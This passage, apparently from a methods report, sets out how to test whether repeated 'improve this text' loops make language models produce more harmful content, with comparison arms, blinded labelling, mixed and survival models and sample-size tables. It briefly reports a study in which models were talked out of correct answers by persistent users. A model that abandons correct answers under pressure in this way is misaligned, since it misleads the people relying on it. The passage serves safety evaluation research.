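8. Have people label samples from early and late rounds under the same conditions, and correct each round's rate with its own error rates.

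The human review in *SafeStart* followed several of these rules. The annotators didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, and they saw the two answers to a prompt in different sessions. But both annotators labelled every answer, so they could have remembered the first answer to a prompt when they labelled the second. To rule this out in a refinement experiment, each rater would have to see only one text from a chain. A chain with ten rounds has eleven texts, so it would need eleven raters, or four if people rated only rounds 0, 1, 5 and 10.

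Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also set an order of priority for mixed answers. An answer with usable harmful content counted as harmful even if it included a refusal, and annotators used the "degenerate" label only for text that neither refused nor attempted the request. This order matters for late rounds because a repetitive text can still contain working instructions. The annotators also had a "partial" label for answers that went along with a request but were too vague to use. Without it, raters would have to put these answers in another category, and they might do so differently for polished text than for rough drafts.

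Blinding will often be incomplete, since a text four times as long as the others is probably from a late round. Researchers can ask raters to guess the round, and guesses much better than chance would show that the texts revealed the round. They can also insert the same known violation into harmless texts from early and late rounds and compare how often the judge catches it. This measures the judge's sensitivity without waiting for rare harmful outputs, though an inserted sentence may be easier to spot than a violation the refinement loop produced.

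## An experiment that would isolate the effect of rounds

An apparent effect of rounds can instead come from extra chances to produce harmful output, the rewriting itself, added length, the model losing track of the task, or inconsistent judging. One experiment with the right comparisons can separate these causes, though no published study of refinement seems to have done so. The design below tests one generator model on text, but it would also work for code with a different judge.

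### Tasks, rounds and the main question

The experiment uses three kinds of task. Ordinary tasks, such as writing the lamp announcement, carry little risk. Borderline tasks, such as writing an advertisement for a food supplement or a leaflet on storing pool chemicals, come close to a policy rule without breaking it. Plainly disallowed tasks call for content the policy forbids, so most of their chains will begin with a refusal. The main analysis uses borderline tasks, where a loop can plausibly add harm or remove it, and the other two kinds are analyzed separately.

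Every chain runs for exactly ten rounds, even if a text turns harmful or stops changing, because stopping some chains early would leave the late rounds with a different mix of tasks from the early ones. The researchers save every prompt and draft. They request a dated version of the model that the provider won't update. They also run all comparison groups in random order over the same days, so that an unnoticed change at the provider would affect every group alike.

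The model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, should stay at the level people use in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. This matters a lot for rare harm, since a task with a 2% risk at the normal setting would probably give a harmless text every time at temperature zero.

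Before collecting any data, the researchers write down one main question: on borderline tasks, does the loop's harm rate at round 10 differ from that of fresh first drafts of the same tasks? The outcome is the difference in percentage points. They also fix the policy text, the judge and the smallest difference that would matter, here one percentage point.

Choosing the primary tests after seeing the results would be risky, because comparing one loop with four other groups at ten rounds on three kinds of task gives 120 tests. If rounds had no effect, about six of these would still be significant at the 5% level. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how conditions such as web search change test results, corrects its primary tests for multiple comparisons and labels the rest exploratory.

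### What each comparison removes

The experiment has five groups, or arms. For each chain, all five start from the same first draft, and any policy or safety rules stay in the prompt throughout.

| Arm | What the model gets in each round | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | The latest draft and "improve this text" | |
| Fresh drafts | The original task, with no draft | Extra chances |
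| Neutral rewrite | The latest draft and an instruction to reword it, keeping meaning, detail and length | Mere reprocessing |
| Matched length | The original task and a target length, with no draft | Length |
| Restated task | The original task, the latest draft and "improve this text" | A lost task |

The fresh-draft arm produces ten more first drafts per chain, so both arms have eleven texts per chain. If fresh drafts are harmful as often as round 10 texts, refining the text has not made it riskier. The researchers should compare the arms using the rate at each round and treat the cumulative risk with more caution. Suppose 1% of texts are harmful at every round in both arms. Eleven independent drafts then have a 10.5% chance of including at least one harmful text. In a refinement loop with a 20% recovery rate, the same 1% rate implies an onset rate of 0.2% and a cumulative risk of 3.0%.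 The loop has fewer affected chains only because a harmful text tends to stay harmful for several rounds.

A model can change a text's meaning whenever it rewords it. For example, repeated rewriting has made claims more certain than their source. The neutral rewrite measures how much harm comes from rewording alone. If it produces as much harm as the plain loop, the request for improvement is not the cause.

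For the matched-length arm, the researchers measure the plain loop's text at each round and ask the model for a new first draft of the same length. Models often miss a length target, so the study should report how close the drafts came. If 600-word first drafts are harmful as often as 600-word refined texts, length can account for the rise in harmful output, though the loop still caused the extra length.

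The arm that restates the task shows how much of the effect comes from leaving the original task out of the prompt. It is also the fairer comparison with the fresh drafts, because their prompts include the original task too.

Suppose that at round 10 the harm rate is 2.5% in the plain loop, 1.0% in fresh drafts, 1.2% in neutral rewrites, 1.4% in drafts of matched length and 2.3% with the task restated. Restating the task would then remove only 0.2 points of the 1.5-point rise over fresh drafts, and neither rewording nor length would explain much of it. The main remaining candidate would be the instruction to improve. These gaps shouldn't be added up as shares of the total because the effects may overlap. For example, a model that loses track of the task may also write longer texts.

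### Crossing the draft with the history

More rounds make the draft more refined and, in loops that keep earlier versions, make the history longer. To separate these two effects, the researchers pick chains whose drafts at rounds 1 and 9 are both harmless. They have the model improve each draft once with only that draft in the history and once with eight other versions before it.

A round 1 draft has only one real predecessor, so the researchers have to make the eight versions, for example as neutral rewrites of that draft. They make the same kind of history for the round 9 draft. The table uses invented numbers to show the onset rates expected under three simple explanations.

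| Draft | History | Only the draft matters | Only the history matters | Harm needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Short | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Round 1 | Long | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Round 9 | Short | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Round 9 | Long | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last column shows an interaction because a long history adds two points to a late draft but nothing to an early one. Varying the draft only with a short history, and the history only with an early draft, would not reveal this interaction.

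The manufactured history is a weakness because a real history may contain a rejected harmful draft, which the model might copy. A sensible addition would be a condition in which the late draft keeps its real history.

For each combination, the experiment should also run several continuations from the same draft, say five, because a single continuation can't show whether harm is spread across many drafts or concentrated in a few. Suppose 100 drafts are continued five times each, and ten of the 500 resulting texts are harmful. If those ten come from ten different drafts, many drafts carry a small risk. If they come from only two, those two drafts led to harm every time, and reading them would probably reveal why.

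Crossing several factors is practical on a large scale. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight older or smaller models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They combined four factors into 64 conditions and ran 84,540 trials. Telling the agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at any step by 8.65, while letting agents see each other's choices made almost no difference to the overall rate. Taking the small reward is not a harmful output, but the same method could separate the effects of drafts and histories.

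### Counting flips between arms

The simplest test of the main question pairs the loop's round 10 text with one fresh draft of the same task. Suppose 1,000 tasks give these results:

| | Fresh draft harmful | Fresh draft harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Loop text harmful | 4 | 18 |
| Loop text harmless | 6 | 972 |

The harm rate is 2.2% for the loop and 1.0% for fresh drafts. McNemar's test uses only the 24 tasks on which the arms disagree. If the arms were equally risky, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then occur about 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). For larger numbers, a common approximation is

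(N₁ − N₂)² / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ counts the tasks on which only the loop's text is harmful and N₂ those on which only the fresh draft is. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 144/24, or 6.

Some tasks lead to riskier texts in both arms, and pairing removes this variation from the comparison. Miller recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data. The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If each task has several chains, the researchers can pick one per task at random for this test, or use them all and resample whole tasks to get the interval.

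The same test can compare round 0 with round 10 within the loop. N₁ then counts net onsets and N₂ counts net recoveries. A significant result shows that the harm rate changed, but it can change even when the onset and recovery rates stay constant across rounds.

### A model for all rounds

McNemar's test uses two texts per task and ignores the rest. A logistic model with random effects can use every round and every arm. Let *p* be the probability that a particular text is harmful. The model is

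log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + τ(k) + γ(g,k) + u(i) + v(j).

The left side is the log-odds of harm, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

- μ, the log-odds of harm in the first draft of a typical task.
- τ(k), the change between round 0 and round *k* in the fresh-draft arm. It should be close to zero, because the numbering of fresh drafts is arbitrary.
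- γ(g,k), the additional change in arm *g* at round *k*. This is the round-by-arm term, and for the plain loop it is the quantity of interest.
- u(i), the extra risk of task *i*, which all its texts share.
- v(j), the extra risk of chain *j*, which all the texts in that chain share.

The last two are random effects. The model treats them as draws from two bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide each curve is.

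If γ(g,10) is 0.7 for the plain loop, ten rounds roughly double the odds of harm compared with fresh drafts. A 1% risk on a task would rise to 2%, and a 10% risk to about 18%. The researchers should therefore convert the result to percentage points and average it over all the tasks.

The effect of the loop probably differs between tasks, and the mixed model needs another random effect to allow for that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports one comparison between a human reviewer and GPT-5.2 in which a paired test gave p = 0.046 and a mixed model gave p < 0.001 on the same data. The paper attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power. That may be right, but the model let the reviewed papers differ only in their overall level and treated the gap between reviewers as the same for every paper, which can make a result look more certain than it is.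 If a paired test and a mixed model disagree this much about a loop, the paired test is the safer guide.

Mixed models are standard in other sciences but still uncommon in AI testing. In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for using them. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, mixed models gave similar averages to simpler methods on data from 22 language models and often had narrower intervals, but they required more assumptions.

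The summary also distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a refinement loop, running more chains on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate for those tasks. Only adding tasks can substantially improve the estimate for the wider population, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version. Its main advantage is partial pooling, which uses data from similar groups to inform the estimate for a group with little data. For example, an estimate for supplement advertisements, based on 15 tasks, would move towards the average for all borderline tasks. This makes estimates for small groups less variable, but it could also hide a problem that exists in only one of them. Pooling ordinary tasks with disallowed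 ones would be unwise, since there is little reason to expect more rounds to affect them similarly.

### Why the trend need not be a straight line

The model above has a separate γ for each round because there is good reason to doubt that the effect is linear, though a single slope would need less data. Kim and colleagues' loop achieved nearly all of its reduction in the first round, GPT-5 alternated between better and worse programs when some tests were wrong, and even the two-rate model gives a curve that flattens.

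A straight line fitted to the harm rate across rounds can miss an effect completely. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% by round 5 and returns to 1% by round 10, the best-fitting line is flat.

Estimating ten separate terms makes each one noisy, so the researchers should choose one or two summaries in advance. They can answer the main question with the difference at round 10. A reasonable test for a late rise is the average over rounds 6 to 10 minus the average over rounds 1 to 5, which would largely cancel out an alternating pattern.

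### Onset, recovery and first failures

A rise in the harm rate could come from more onsets or fewer recoveries, so each needs its own model. The onset model uses only steps that begin with a harmless text and estimates the chance that the next text is harmful. The recovery model uses only steps that begin with a harmful text and estimates the chance that the next is harmless. Both can have the same terms as the main model. The most direct evidence that later rounds are more dangerous would be a rise in the onset rate or a fall in the recovery rate in those rounds, compared with the neutral rewrite.

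Fitting these models takes a lot of data. With 3,000 chains, ten rounds and a steady harm rate of 1%, about 29,700 steps begin with a harmless text and 300 with a harmful one. An onset rate of 0.2% would give about 60 onsets. A split of 20 in the first five rounds and 40 in the last five would be fairly good evidence of a rise in the onset rate, but 25 and 35 could easily be chance. The estimated recovery rate would be uncertain by about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points with all rounds pooled, and by about 14 points for a single round. Starting some extra chains from drafts known to be harmful would estimate the recovery rate more precisely.

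An inconsistent judge could ruin this part of the analysis. In *SafeStart*, rerunning an unchanged model produced an apparent onset rate of 0.9%, more than four times the 0.2% assumed here. Human reviewers should therefore check every apparent onset and recovery without knowing the round or the arm.

A survival model asks when a chain first produces a harmful text. Let T be the round of that first failure, counting only chains with a harmless first draft. The hazard is the chance of failing at round *k* after reaching it without a failure:

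h(k) = P(T = k, given T ≥ k).

The share of chains with no failure up to round *k* is

S(k) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(k)].

With hazards of 2%, 1% and 1%, the share after three rounds is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96.0%. To estimate the hazard, each chain contributes one row of data per round until its first failure. A chain that fails at round 4 contributes three zeros and a one. A chain that never fails contributes ten zeros and is called right-censored, because any failure would have come after the experiment ended. A logistic model of these rows, with a separate term for each round, is a discrete-time hazard model:

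log[h(k)/(1 − h(k))] = α(k) + βX + u(i).

Here α(k) is the baseline for round *k*, X describes the arm, β is the arm's effect, and u(i) is again the task's own risk. Testing whether the arms diverge over time requires letting β vary with the round. Leaving out u(i) would be a serious mistake, because differences in risk between tasks would then look like a falling hazard.

Bogdanov and colleagues used a model of this form, without the task term. Pooled over all conditions, 6.2% of agents gave in at the first step and few did in later steps. Mixing very different models and conditions could produce part of this drop, but risk also changed over time within some models. Claude 3 Haiku's risk was low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B's had an early and a late peak. A straight line would fit only Claude 3 Haiku's pattern well.

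Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, tracked nine models through up to eight attempts to talk them out of a correct answer. Sudden changes between consecutive user messages were associated with a higher risk of a first wrong answer, while greater total drift was associated with a longer time before one. They conclude that gradual drift protects against wrong answers.

The second result, the association between high total drift and long survival, needs caution because total drift is a sum over turns and so accumulates as a conversation continues. One of the paper's two main models uses summaries of the whole conversation, so long survival may cause high drift rather than result from it. The other model compares conversations turn by turn and shows an association in the same direction, so some of the association may be real. A study of refinement can avoid this problem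 by predicting each round's risk only from what was known before that round.

Both studies count something other than harm. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) comes closer, with survival curves for the first unsafe reply in ten-turn conversations with image-and-text models. A reply counts as unsafe if it scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the paper reports that its method's advantage holds at other thresholds. But survival curves omit what happens after the first unsafe reply, so they can't replace the recovery model.

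### How many tasks and chains

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between two arms. With 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists) and a 5% significance level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and K is the number of outputs per task in each arm. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between repeated outputs for the same task in arms A and B, and ω² measures how much the difference in risk between the arms varies from task to task.

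If the harm rate is 1% in one arm and 2% in the other, with one output per task and outputs independent between arms, the variances add to 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0295. Dividing by the squared difference between the rates, 0.01², and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,300 independent outputs per arm.

Outputs for the same task are not independent, so the required number of outputs must be multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of outputs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten outputs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, which raises the required number to about 8,600. The table gives the totals for other choices.

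| Chains per task | Tasks | Chains per arm | Texts per arm over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 860 | 8,600 | 86,000 |

Going from five chains per task to ten reduces the number of tasks needed by only 160 and adds 35,000 texts. No number of chains would bring the number of tasks below about 700. Two chains per task seems a good compromise, since with only one it would be impossible to tell whether harmful output was due to the task or to chance.

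The ten outputs here are the final texts of ten chains. Ten rounds of one chain would give much less information, because each text keeps most of the previous one. In a two-rate loop with a recovery rate of 20% and very few onsets, the correlation between neighbouring rounds is about 0.8, so ten rounds give only about as much information about the average harm rate as two independent texts.

Running the same tasks in both arms lowers these numbers. With ten outputs per task, the experiment needs 860 tasks if a task's risks in the two arms are uncorrelated, about 530 if their correlation is 0.5, and about 330 if it is 0.8. Planning for 860 tasks is safer until a pilot has measured the correlation. With one loop chain per task, using all ten fresh drafts also reduces the number of tasks needed from 2,300 to 1,800.

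The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 between arithmetic problems made from the same template, and a median of 0.034 between programming tasks from the same software project. With ten outputs per task, these values would require about 17,700 and 3,000 outputs per arm, respectively. Both correlations concern whether answers to related problems are correct, so neither directly estimates the correlation between repeated texts on one task.

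The arithmetic result also suggests that variants of the same task are a poor substitute for distinct tasks. Scores on a hundred problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, and 2.7 points when each had its own template. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Fifty supplement advertisements that differ only in the product's name would probably give unreliable scores for the same reason.

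Qiu found that a pilot on 15 other questions predicted the loss of precision well. The predicted ratio between the two standard deviations was 3.49, and the ratio in the test was 3.52. The simple design effect gave 2.77 because it did not account for how the problems had been drawn. The pilots were much less reliable for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Their estimates of the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61, and the corrected 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 76% of the time. Cumulative risk is the same kind of quantity, so its intervals are less reliable than those for the rate at round 10.

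The baseline rate matters even more than the correlation. These are the numbers needed to detect a doubling:

| Rate in fresh drafts | Rate in the loop | Independent outputs per arm | Ten outputs per task, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 87,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 8,600 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 1,600 |

An experiment on ordinary tasks alone would therefore be very expensive. Borderline tasks make a doubling much easier to detect, but the result may not apply to ordinary requests.

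When harm is rare, a few tasks will produce most of it. If task risks follow a beta distribution, a common model for unequal risks, with an average of 1% and a correlation of 0.3 between outputs for the same task, ten outputs for each of 860 tasks would include about 86 harmful ones. These would come from only about 36 tasks. The researchers should read all 36, since one badly worded task could account for a noticeable share of the result. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that a mixture of beta distributions, fitted to five trials per task, closely matched results from 80 trials. The fresh-draft arm could therefore need fewer outputs, though five trials will give little information about tasks with a risk near 1%.

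### When no output is harmful

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval fails when none of the sampled outputs are harmful. It estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero gives an interval of zero width, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out. If the true rate were 1%, about 37% of experiments with 100 outputs would find no harmful ones.

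A better upper bound is the rate above which zero harmful outputs would be unlikely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. Zero harmful outputs in 300 is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 1%. This bound is one-sided. For two-sided intervals, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and both have an upper limit slightly above 1.2% in this case.

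Correlated outputs weaken the bound. If outputs for the same task have a correlation of 0.3, ten harmless outputs for each of 100 ordinary tasks are worth about 270 independent ones, so the bound is 1.1% instead of 0.3%. The correlation has to come from another source, because a sample with no harmful outputs contains no information about it.

### How to read the results

The researchers should agree on the readings before they see the data, just as they do with the main question.

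| Pattern of results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Cumulative risk grows with the number of texts, but the rate at each round matches fresh drafts | More chances only |
| The rate rises and levels off, while onset and recovery stay constant | The loop is settling at its own level, and later rounds are no more dangerous |
| Onset rises or recovery falls in late rounds, and the rise remains with the task restated and against drafts of matched length | A true rise in risk per round |
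| The plain loop rises as it moves away from the task, and the restated-task loop does not | A drift effect, caused by losing the task |
| Drafts of matched length are as harmful as the refined texts | Length explains the rise |
| The neutral rewrite rises as much as the plain loop | Reprocessing is enough to cause the rise |
| The model judge reports a rise that blind human labels do not confirm | A judging artefact |
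| The difference at round 10 is close to zero, and its interval excludes one point in either direction | No detectable effect of the size that matters |

The last row requires more than a non-significant test. In an experiment with 80% power to detect a one-point change, the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.0 would therefore exclude a one-point change, but an estimate of 0.4 would give an interval from −0.3 to 1.1, which includes both no change and a one-point change.

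More than one row can apply to the same loop. A rise might come partly from length and partly from the judge, and the corrected gap sizes are then more informative than a single label. Drift can also persist when the task is restated if the instruction itself asks for something new. The study then needs an extra comparison with fresh drafts on the new subjects.

### What would differ in a deployed system

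The experiment runs every chain for ten rounds, while a real loop may stop after two. Because every round is saved, researchers can partly correct for this difference by applying a stopping rule afterwards, such as "stop when less than 5% of the text changes", and counting how many of the texts the loop would have delivered are harmful. This works only if the rule doesn't affect the content of the drafts. If a judge's comments go back to the writer, they change every later draft, so researchers have to run that system to test it.

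Content filters raise the same difficulty. If a filter only checks the final text, researchers can use the saved texts to count the harmful outputs it would have caught. But if the filter sends a draft back for repair, it becomes part of the loop and may change the onset and the recovery rate. Some commercial models also have filters that outside researchers can't turn off or observe, so the rates measured for those models would describe the model and its filter together.

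The harm rate of a deployed system also depends on which tasks people bring to it. The experiment deliberately includes a far higher share of borderline tasks than ordinary users would bring, so its overall harm rate can't be used as an estimate for a deployed system. A developer who knows the real mix of tasks can reweight the results for each kind, but ordinary tasks would get most of the weight, and their rates are the least certain. People may also edit drafts between rounds or change their minds about what they want, and no arm of the experiment includes that.
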